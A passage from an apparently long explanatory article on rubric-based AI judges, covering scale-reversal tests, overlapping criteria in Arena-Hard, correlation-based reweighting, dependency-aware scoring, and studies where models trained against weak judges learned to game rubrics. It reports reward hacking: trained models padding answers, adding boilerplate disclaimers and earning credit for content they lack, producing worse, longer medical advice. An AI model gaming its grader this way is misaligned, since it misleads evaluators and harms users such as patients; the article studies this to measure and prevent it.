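The 36% figure is also uncertain. Roy and colleagues had three people label 42 high-scoring answers, some from the attacks and some ordinary. The checker flagged 22 as exploits, but at least two of the three annotators agreed on only 16 of those, and they found three others that it had missed. Roy and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because a stronger attacker might find more exploits. However, the checker's false alarms push the rate up, so the true rate for this attacker could be lower.

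The 10-point improvement is more trustworthy than the 36% figure, because the same attacker, judge and checker produced both the before and after figures. But the researchers also used this kind of attack to choose the edits, so the new wording may offer less protection against an attacker that uses different methods.

### When the wording itself moves the judge

Some changes in wording affect scores without changing what a criterion measures. On a five-point scale, 5 usually means excellent and 1 very poor. If a developer reverses the numbers, the levels keep their meaning, so a judge should give the opposite number. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* with seven judges on five benchmarks. They subtracted each reversed score from 6 (or from 11 on a ten-point scale) to convert it back to the usual scale, then compared it with the original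 score.

Judges don't always repeat their own scores, so Kim and colleagues also ran the original rubric twice. Gemma-4-31B, a freely downloadable Google model, gave news summaries the same score 97.7% of the time when the numbering stayed the same and 80.8% of the time when it was reversed. In 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the numbering reduced agreement by more than 2 percentage points beyond the normal variation between repeat runs.

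Few real rubrics use 1 for the best work, so ordinary scores are not necessarily wrong by that much. But the result shows that judges partly follow a habit of treating high numbers as good, even when the rubric says otherwise. On the news summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected when checking whether a summary's claims matched the source article, and most affected when scoring coherence or relevance, which are harder to define. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges are steadier when they have something definite to check. There are exceptions, such as the safety criteria on another benchmark, which were fairly explicit but still among the most affected.

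Averaging the scores from both numberings usually improved the match with human ratings, but much of that benefit may come from scoring twice. Averaging one run in each direction never clearly beat both of the same-direction averages in any of 20 settings.

A criterion's text can also reveal the likely verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They had a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, mark answers from four models, then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the criterion alone. The classifier's accuracy, averaged across met and unmet criteria, ranged from 80% to 88% depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 50% for guessing.

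This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers. Some requirements are hard to meet, and a teacher can predict that most students will get a hard exam question wrong before reading their answers. Bagaria and colleagues therefore kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge one answer written to meet it and another written to violate it. The judge got both right in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44% and reversed the correct verdicts in 18%.

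A second test kept the answer the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. These figures are harder to interpret because an answer can correctly fail both versions. For example, if one version asks the answer to recommend a drug and the other asks it to advise against the drug, an answer that never mentions the drug meets neither. In most of the unchanged cases, the judge had marked both versions as unmet. The first test is better evidence of a problem, but its judge was a small model from 2024, and larger judges may do much better.

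*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubric interference, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion changes depending on which other criteria it considers at the same time, even though the answer being judged stays the same.

A poor rubric can make a judge reject an answer that it would have preferred without one. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two small models as judges and tested them on 300 difficult pairs of answers in which the worse answer had the more attractive style. The untrained version of each model wrote several rubrics for every pair, and GPT-5 rated the quality of the rubrics from 1 to 5.

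| Rubric given to the judge | Judge based on Tulu3-8B | Judge based on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% correct | 61.0% correct |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated 1 or 2 | 39.6% | 49.3% |

For the Qwen judge, the poor rubrics caused a net loss of about 35 correct verdicts out of 300. In one prompt, someone put a plate on top of an apple and then carried the plate to another room, and the question was where the apple was. The poor rubric's three questions were whether the answer "accurately" explained the apple's final location, whether it gave the initial and final positions of both objects, and whether it avoided dangerous or false information. None of them included the apple's actual location. The better rubric had a question about whether the answer mentioned that the apple had not moved with the plate.

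The table probably exaggerates the effect of wording alone. GPT-5 was given both answers and rated each rubric partly on whether it would lead to the right choice. The low-rated group therefore includes rubrics that favored the wrong answer for reasons other than vagueness.

Kawabata and Sugawara then trained the judges to decide whether each rubric was helpful or misleading, and to ignore the misleading ones. When nine in ten rubrics were poor, the new Qwen judge was correct about 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary one. They also trained the model that wrote the rubrics. In a blind check of 80 rubrics written before this training and 80 written after, the share that relied only on abstract questions such as "Is it accurate?" fell from 33.8% to 5.0%, but the share that demanded something the prompt hadn't asked for rose from 12.5% to 18.8%.

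## Arena-Hard and the problem of overlapping criteria

Every criterion in a rubric can be clear and still produce a misleading total if several of them reward the same thing. Suppose a rubric for a history question has four criteria of equal weight:

- states the correct cause of the event
- cites sources
- supports its claims with references
- refers to published research

An answer that gives the wrong cause but lists some books meets the three citation criteria and scores 3/4, while an answer that gives the right cause without sources scores 1/4. In training, this rubric would reward a model three times as much for adding references as for getting the cause right. If the rubric's writer merges the three citation criteria into one, both answers score 1/2. This still overrates the wrong answer, but the writer can fix that by giving correctness more weight.

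*Not All Criteria Matter* uses a question about longer hours to illustrate the same problem. An answer that explains the benefits and drawbacks loses to a less informative answer whose recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

### The Arena-Hard study

Overlap is harder to spot when the criteria have different names. Arena-Hard Auto is a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. A judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's answer, and a program turns the verdicts into a ranking. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. All six judgments used a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

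The study's first measure, schematic adherence, is the share of the variation in the overall verdicts that the five criterion scores explain. The researchers fitted this formula to each judge's verdicts:

overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

The share explained is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the verdicts and their average)

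They also fitted a formula with squares and pairwise products of the scores, in case a judge combined the criteria in a more complicated way.

| Judge | Explained by the simple formula | Explained by the flexible formula | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.8% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 39.4–40.0% | 60.0–60.6% |
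| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 9.5–12.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

Only DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning exceeded 90% unexplained, and only on one of the two sets of models it judged.

The second measure, psychometric validity, concerns whether the criteria measure separate things. It averages three statistics:

validity = (average α + average loading score + 1 − average HTMT) / 3

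- Cronbach's α is high when a criterion's scores on different questions rise and fall together.
- The loading score comes from factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors behind many scores. It is high when a criterion follows its own factor much more closely than any other.
- HTMT (the heterotrait-monotrait ratio) divides the typical correlation between two criteria by the typical correlation within each of them. If scores correlate at 0.50 within each criterion and 0.45 between the two, the ratio is 0.9, and the criteria are almost impossible to tell apart.

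The simplest evidence of overlap was that the criteria were highly correlated. In the first set of models, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, because the five scores together carry little more information than one.

### What the unexplained variation means

Feuer and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation to judges departing from their own rubric. But the instructions also told the judge to decide how much each criterion mattered for the particular question. Correctness might matter most for a legal question and style for a poem. A formula with one fixed set of weights can't capture those changes, so some of the unexplained variation may come from judges following their instructions.

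How much this excuses them depends on how closely the criteria agree on individual answers. If all five scores are nearly identical for each answer, changing the weights barely changes the result, and an unexplained verdict must come from something outside the five scores. If the scores agree only on average across many questions, the choice of weights can matter a lot.

Failed score extraction also adds noise, because the program recorded "no preference" when it couldn't find a score in the judge's output. This happened in about 13% of DeepSeek's judgments on the first set of models, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. These failures probably aren't the main cause, though. QwQ-32B without reasoning left about 60% unexplained on both sets of models, with a failure rate of 5% on one and under 1% on the other.

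A high R² doesn't prove that a judge followed the rubric either. A judge that copied one overall impression into all six ratings would get 100%, so GPT-4o-mini's 74% could partly reflect a failure to separate the criteria.

Arena-Hard converts the judges' verdicts into a final ranking with Elo-style ratings, using the same kind of model as comparative judgement in schools and counting strong preferences three times. The formulas fit these ratings far better than they fit the verdicts: the simple one explained 99.8% of the variation and the flexible one 100%. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the judges' uncertainty. That may be true, but the 100% is weak evidence for it. The conversion leaves one rating per model, and the first set had only 12 models, including the baseline. The flexible formula has 21 coefficients, so it could fit 12 ratings perfectly whatever the judges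 did.

The paper warns that benchmarks like this can produce confident rankings that are "in fact largely noise". More recent evidence on Arena-Hard's questions is more encouraging. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had judges give 42 systems a single overall score on 17 of the questions. With six current judges, one judge could reach a reliability of at least 0.83 given unlimited questions, above the usual threshold of 0.8. The figure was 0.79 when the panel also included a deliberately weak judge, an older one and a duplicate. So a single judge can separate strong systems from weak ones fairly reliably, although the scores separate current frontier models much less well. Anand used no separate criteria, so his result doesn't show that the five scores measure five things.

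### The rubric, the judge or the answers

The overlap comes partly from the rubric itself. According to the rubric, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, so brevity can earn credit twice. Correctness also includes following instructions about style and formatting, which overlaps with the style criterion, and long lists count against an answer under both style and conciseness. Telling the judge not to mix the criteria can't remove the overlap in their definitions.

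The judge can add to the problem through the halo effect, in which its general impression of an answer influences each rating. An answer that reads well may get extra credit for correctness. *Style Outweighs Substance*, an earlier study led by Feuer, found that AI judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that AI judges often conflate fluency with relevance.

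But good qualities also occur together in real answers. The first set of models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. An ideal judge would give a model that can barely write a coherent paragraph low marks for correctness, completeness and style. Including such a model raises the correlations between these criteria even if the judge keeps them separate.

The spread in answer quality also affects α. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. A version of α for yes-or-no items was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Feuer and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing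 judges on the same benchmark, but Zhu points out that α may still not rank the judges by accuracy, because clustered errors can raise it.

To separate the halo effect from real correlation, researchers need human ratings of the same answers. Feuer and colleagues have none for the five criteria, but Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, made such a comparison with school essays. The study estimated halo as the correlation that remained between a marker's separate scores after a statistical model had accounted for the quality of the essay. An initial comparison, using different essays for judges and humans, suggested that the judges had more halo. The result reversed when both marked the same essays:

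| Essay set | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, partly because the estimates change a lot with the method of calculation. The study's more useful finding is that asking for each score in a separate request cut the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16 on another set of essays, so part of the halo came from scoring the qualities together. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch's scoring program sends one criterion per request by default.

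Feuer and colleagues also scored each criterion separately. The scores changed a lot but the ranking of models stayed largely the same, and they concluded that scoring all the criteria at once hadn't caused the failures. A stable ranking can't establish that, because the correlations between criteria could fall by half without changing which model comes first.

Newer judges may also separate criteria better than the four judges in the study. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared how Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored summaries on four criteria. Agreement between Qwen's scores for different criteria never exceeded 0.28, and agreement between Gemma's scores for factual consistency and fluency was −0.42. However, both judges grouped the criteria differently from human experts. The agreement statistic also counts a constant gap between two scores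 as disagreement, so a judge that always scored fluency two points above consistency would appear to separate them.

All three causes probably contributed to the Arena-Hard result. The rubric clearly rewards brevity more than once, but the 0.93 figure can't show how much of the correlation this repetition caused.

### Splitting, filtering and reweighting

A rubric's writer can delete an obviously duplicate criterion by hand. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) automate this with a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition. They compare scoring on overlapping criteria to a doctor ordering two blood tests for inflammation and counting the results as independent evidence.

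The method starts with a language model that reads the question and eight sample answers and proposes criteria. It then repeats three steps:

1. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, it might split "gives safety advice" into "names the serious side effects" and "warns against alcohol".
2. A filter removes misaligned criteria, meaning those that favor answers from a weak model (Llama3-8B) over answers from a stronger one (GPT-4o).
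3. Another filter, also a language model, removes criteria that substantially overlap with others.

The process stops after the filters reject 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, a test made up of difficult pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The misalignment filter is crude because the stronger model isn't better in every respect. Shen and colleagues recommend turning it off where people may prefer a more cautious or shorter answer.

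Adding criteria helps less when they overlap. In a simplified version of the researchers' analysis, the formula showing that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes also applies to criteria. Seven equally informative criteria whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.5 independent ones, and 20 are worth only 3.0.

The last stage therefore gives correlated criteria less weight:

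w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) · 1

Here w is the list of weights, Σ is the covariance matrix (a table of how the criteria's scores vary together), and 1 is a column of ones. The power −1/2 is the matrix version of dividing by a square root. Estimating Σ requires only scored answers, with no human labels. If k criteria vary equally, have correlation r with each other and are unrelated to the rest, each gets this weight relative to an independent criterion:

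1 / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

If the three citation criteria in the history rubric have a correlation of 0.9, each gets a weight of 1/√2.8, or 0.60. Their combined weight is 1.79, compared with 1 for correctness. The wrong answer with citations falls from 75% to 64%, and the correct answer without them rises from 25% to 36%. The weights reduce the double counting but don't remove it. Even if the three criteria were practically identical, the wrong answer would score 63%, so the filter that deletes duplicates is still necessary.

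Shen and colleagues tested the method with two judges on JudgeBench and on PPE, a large collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
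| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Split and filtered, weights chosen by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Split and filtered, correlation weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

The headline gain is 17.7 percentage points, for GPT-4o on JudgeBench. Showing sample answers to the model that wrote the rubric accounts for 11.2 of those points. Splitting and filtering add 3.2, and the correlation weights add 3.3 over equal weights. JudgeBench had 350 pairs, so 3.3 points is about 12 pairs. The correlation weights helped in all four columns, but they never beat weights chosen by a model by more than 1.3 points.

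The sample answers also complicate the comparison, because half of them came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT-4o supplied them all, the full method's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. On questions with a correct answer, a model that has seen good solutions can put the solution into the rubric, which helps the judge for reasons unrelated to overlap.

The researchers also used the rubrics to train two small models. The training reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. Because that reward is the score on the training rubrics, scores on BiGGen Bench, a separate test of general abilities, are more informative. Qwen3-4B improved from 77.9% to 82.8% with correlation weights and to 81.3% with equal weights. Llama 3.1-8B improved from 67.0% to 71.1% with correlation weights and to 68.6% with equal weights.

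### Criteria that depend on one another

Merging the citation criteria left the right and wrong answers tied at 1/2. The tie seems wrong partly because citations are worth little when they support a false claim. The two remaining criteria measure different things, but the value of the citations depends on whether the answer is correct.

Chen and colleagues define a rubric's criteria as, among other things, mutually independent, but in many real rubrics the criteria depend on one another. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) mapped these dependencies in HealthBench's medical rubrics and found that the average rubric had 11.5 criteria and about 11 dependencies. Some criteria are prerequisites for others, as correctness is for citations. Others determine whether a criterion applies. For example, a penalty for leaving out a warning about medical uncertainty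 makes sense only if the answer gives clinical advice.

Their method, GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards), reduces a criterion's score when the answer fails a criterion it depends on. If criterion i depends on criterion j, then

adjusted scoreᵢ = judge's scoreᵢ × (adjusted scoreⱼ + (1 − adjusted scoreⱼ) × λ)

Here λ is the share of the credit an answer keeps when it fails criterion j. The researchers set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when the criterion wouldn't apply at all. A criterion with several dependencies gets one factor for each. If correctness is a strong prerequisite for citations in the merged history rubric, the wrong answer keeps 0.2 points for its citations and scores 0.2/2, or 10%. The correct answer without citations still gets 50%.

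Lv and colleagues trained two small models with rubrics for medical conversations, writing and legal reasoning. These are the average scores on the three benchmarks:

| How the reward combined the criteria | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, ignoring dependencies | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, with the dependencies written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
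| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict rule did worse than ignoring the dependencies, probably because one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes all the credit that depends on it. Rewriting the criteria achieved about half of GEAR's gain without a new scoring formula. In the history rubric, the rewritten criterion might be "cites sources, and the cause it gives is correct". This is a compound criterion, which is harder for judges to apply.

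Some of the evidence for GEAR comes from human judgments. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the GEAR-trained model's answer in 72.9% of the cases where they had a preference. However, they were judging how well the answers fit the rubric, not checking the facts as experts. Two annotators also checked 180 of the mapped dependencies and accepted 91.7% as real, but they didn't look for dependencies missing from the map.

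GEAR handles only criteria that support or activate others. It can't represent alternatives, such as a rubric that accepts either of two treatments. It also can't restore credit when one early mistake makes an answer fail several later criteria.

### When overlap is harmless or intended

Two criteria can be strongly correlated and still both belong in a rubric. As Aich and colleagues noted, a criterion that depends on another isn't necessarily redundant. For example, a program that compiles but fails its tests is closer to working than one that doesn't compile, and a developer may want to give it partial credit.

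A correlation between the scores for two criteria doesn't show whether the criteria repeat each other or measure different merits that good answers tend to share. Knowledgeable answers may tend to give both the correct dose of a drug and its serious side effects, so the scores for those criteria would be correlated. A formula that gives correlated criteria less weight would reduce the weight of both, even though a patient needs both facts. Someone has to read the criteria to decide whether they overlap.

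Overlap also doesn't harm a ranking if every answer gets the same credit from it. If all the history answers cite sources, the three citation criteria add three points to each and leave the order unchanged. They still raise the percentage scores, which matters if there is a pass mark.

Rubric writers sometimes repeat a requirement on purpose to make it count for more, but raising the weight of a single criterion does this more openly. A better reason for repetition is to reduce the effect of a judge's random errors by asking about the same quality in several ways, as psychologists do in questionnaires. The repeated criteria should then share one criterion's weight. In the history rubric, each of the three citation criteria would be worth a third of a point, and the two answers would tie, as they did after the merger.

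## Medical and science training where the rubric had few penalties

Overlapping criteria give some merits too much credit. A rubric can also deduct too little for mistakes and padding, which does the most damage when the rubric is used in training. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training, documented a case where using a better judge did not fix the problem.

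The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, freely downloadable model, on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. For each question, the model produced 16 answers for a judge to score. In each subject, one copy learned from the scores of a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another from those of a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but took no part in the training.

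This table compares the two judges' verdicts with the panel's majority vote before training:

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly passed, medicine | Wrongly passed, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Developers often use weak judges anyway, because training requires a huge number of verdicts and strong judges cost much more.

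### Credit for things the answer didn't do

To track the judge's errors during training, the researchers tested the model on 300 questions every 25 steps. They looked only at criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 100 points and the whole panel rejects 40 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

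Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose by about 25 percentage points when larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with the weak judge.

A rate of 65% means that most of the latest gains were false, not that 65% of the model's total score was. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer, which partly explains the rise here, since the panel's scores leveled off while the weak judge's kept climbing. On HealthBench, the collection of medical conversations with clinicians' criteria, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached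 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

The panel can also be wrong, so some of the credits it rejected may have been deserved. On a separate set of answers labeled by medical and science experts, the panel models' F1 scores, averaged over passes and fails, were between 79 and 81. The strong judge scored 80, and the weak judge scored only a few points lower, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the wrong credits into three types:

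- Half-met compound criteria made up 36.0%. Usually the criterion required two things and the answer contained one.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a claim without the reason or qualification that the criterion also required.
- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, accepting the right general topic or a related idea in place of the specific claim.

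The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Compound criteria probably caused more than the 36.0% of errors attributed to them. A criterion such as "recommends a blood test and explains why" is also compound, and cases with a missing reason or qualification made up another 16.6% of the total. With those included, about half of the wrong credits involved a criterion that required more than one thing. Rubric writers can prevent many of these errors by splitting such criteria.

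The judge's instructions made compound criteria even harder to apply, because they did not require answers to cover examples listed after "such as" or "including". A writer who used "including" to introduce a strict requirement would therefore have accidentally made it optional.

Fan and Yoon (2026) tested in *MetaRubric* whether a judge's credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that a particular criterion required, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the criteria, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and left the required content, GPT-4o-mini passed 93.1% and GPT-5.4-mini passed 95.0%. The test relies on GPT-5.5 having removed all of the relevant content, but even allowing for a fair number of mistakes, the judges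 would still have passed many criteria without the required content.

In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the requirement as met.

A model learns to exploit some weaknesses in a judge faster than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a reward bonus for one arbitrary feature at a time. In their instruction-following runs, the model began to exploit a bonus for certain words at about step 116, and a bonus for a rigid format only at about step 301. The words had appeared more often in successful answers early in training, so the model was already learning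 to use them. Extra detail in medical answers may spread in the same way, because good answers tend to be detailed.

### A stopping signal from the model itself

Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the model being trained. They called it the self-internalization gap and measured it in three steps:

1. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
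2. They calculated how probable the model considered those same answers with the rubric in its instructions and without it.
3. They subtracted one from the other:

gap = average log probability without the rubric − average log probability with the rubric

The averages are per token (a word or piece of a word). If a typical token has a probability of 0.20 with the rubric and 0.10 without it, the gap is ln(0.10) − ln(0.20), or −0.69. The gap approaches zero as the model learns to write, without the rubric, the same text it would write if it could see the rubric.

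This target is hard to reach. Before training, the panel gave medical answers an average score of 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the average without the rubric above 0.38.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the judge's own scores gave no reason to stop. But the practical benefit was modest. In medicine with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the judge's score was highest.

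The gap can't show that the rubric is missing something, because the model's target is an answer written for the same rubric. It can still show that training has stopped producing such answers. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end, so a developer relying on it would have kept training a model whose answers were getting worse in other ways.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

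To look for design flaws, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the version trained with the strong judge. The panel models judged pairs of answers to 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows the changes for the same two models on HealthBench questions.

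| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It covered more of what the patient might need, but it also had more errors and much more padding.

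Rubric-free judging also favored the original model in the other three runs. With a stronger judge, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. So the weaker judge's errors had caused much of the decline, especially in science. Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics caused the rest.

### Where the points were

They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics by what each one checked. This table shows how the points were distributed, and how often the original and trained models met each kind of criterion:

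| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
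| Is free of factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% fit neither group. HealthBench was less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones, partly because its physicians included criteria with negative points.

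The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add because a line like "consult a doctor" fits any medical answer and requires no knowledge of the disease.

Rubrics end up with few penalties because desirable content is easier to list than errors. Someone who knows a drug can write down the correct dose, the main side effects and the warning about alcohol. But there are endless possible false statements about it, and which ones matter depends on what the model writes. Some bad behaviors also appear only during training, after the rubric is finished.

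Unnecessary content is just as hard to anticipate. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chemistry question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, and so does one that adds an irrelevant fact about how well the milky substance dissolves in acid.

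A general criterion such as "contains no errors" is usually ungrounded. It is also all-or-nothing, so after an answer's first error, further errors don't lower its score.

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for meeting a certain criterion and 3 points for containing no errors. An extra paragraph has a 30% chance of meeting the criterion and a 20% chance of introducing an error. On average, adding it to an error-free answer gains 1.5 points and loses 0.6. If the answer already has an error, the paragraph loses nothing. In both cases, the model raises its expected score by writing more.

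Many of the presence-based criteria were carefully written. One required the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A false statement can't meet that criterion, though it could meet one like "states a dose". The problem is the sentences in an answer that no criterion covers.

### How strong the evidence is

Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics, so they could show only that the rise in presence-based scores was correlated with the other changes. They compared answers to the same question from eight stages of training, because answers to hard questions tend to meet fewer criteria and contain more errors, which would have distorted a comparison across questions. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims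 that were false had almost no correlation with the number of these criteria met (−0.01).

Responses that met more of these criteria tended to make more claims, but they didn't have a higher error rate per claim. This affects the ratings because the rubric-free judges were told to score factual correctness by the number of errors. One or two false claims meant a 5, three or four a 3, and five or more a 1. An answer three times as long would lose points even if its error rate stayed the same. More false statements are still worse for a patient, but the fall of 0.85 doesn't show that the model knew less medicine.

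The rubric-free judges also had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, fully accurate answer. Different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the original model. The human experts had checked the panel's verdicts on individual criteria, but not its judgments of which answer was better overall.

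The effect was smaller on HealthBench, where the rubric-free judges preferred the original model on 57% of questions, excluding ties. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics can't explain the difference because the model never trained on them and the rubric-free judges never saw them. A likelier reason is that the trained model's answers to HealthBench questions were shorter, averaging 3,444 characters.

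Each setting also had only one training run, but later work reproduced the medical result, so it was probably not an accident of that run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a newer small model, Qwen3-4B, three times on RubricHub's medical questions. The model's HealthBench score on question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When someone wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long answer.

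That study also used two judges without rubrics. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model's answers in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model's answers in only 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90.3%, so a conclusion about the science answers could depend entirely on the choice of judge.

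### Missing penalties or the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead blames the decline on the weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for missing the most important advice, much as Messick objected. The study tested this by changing how the reward combined the criteria:

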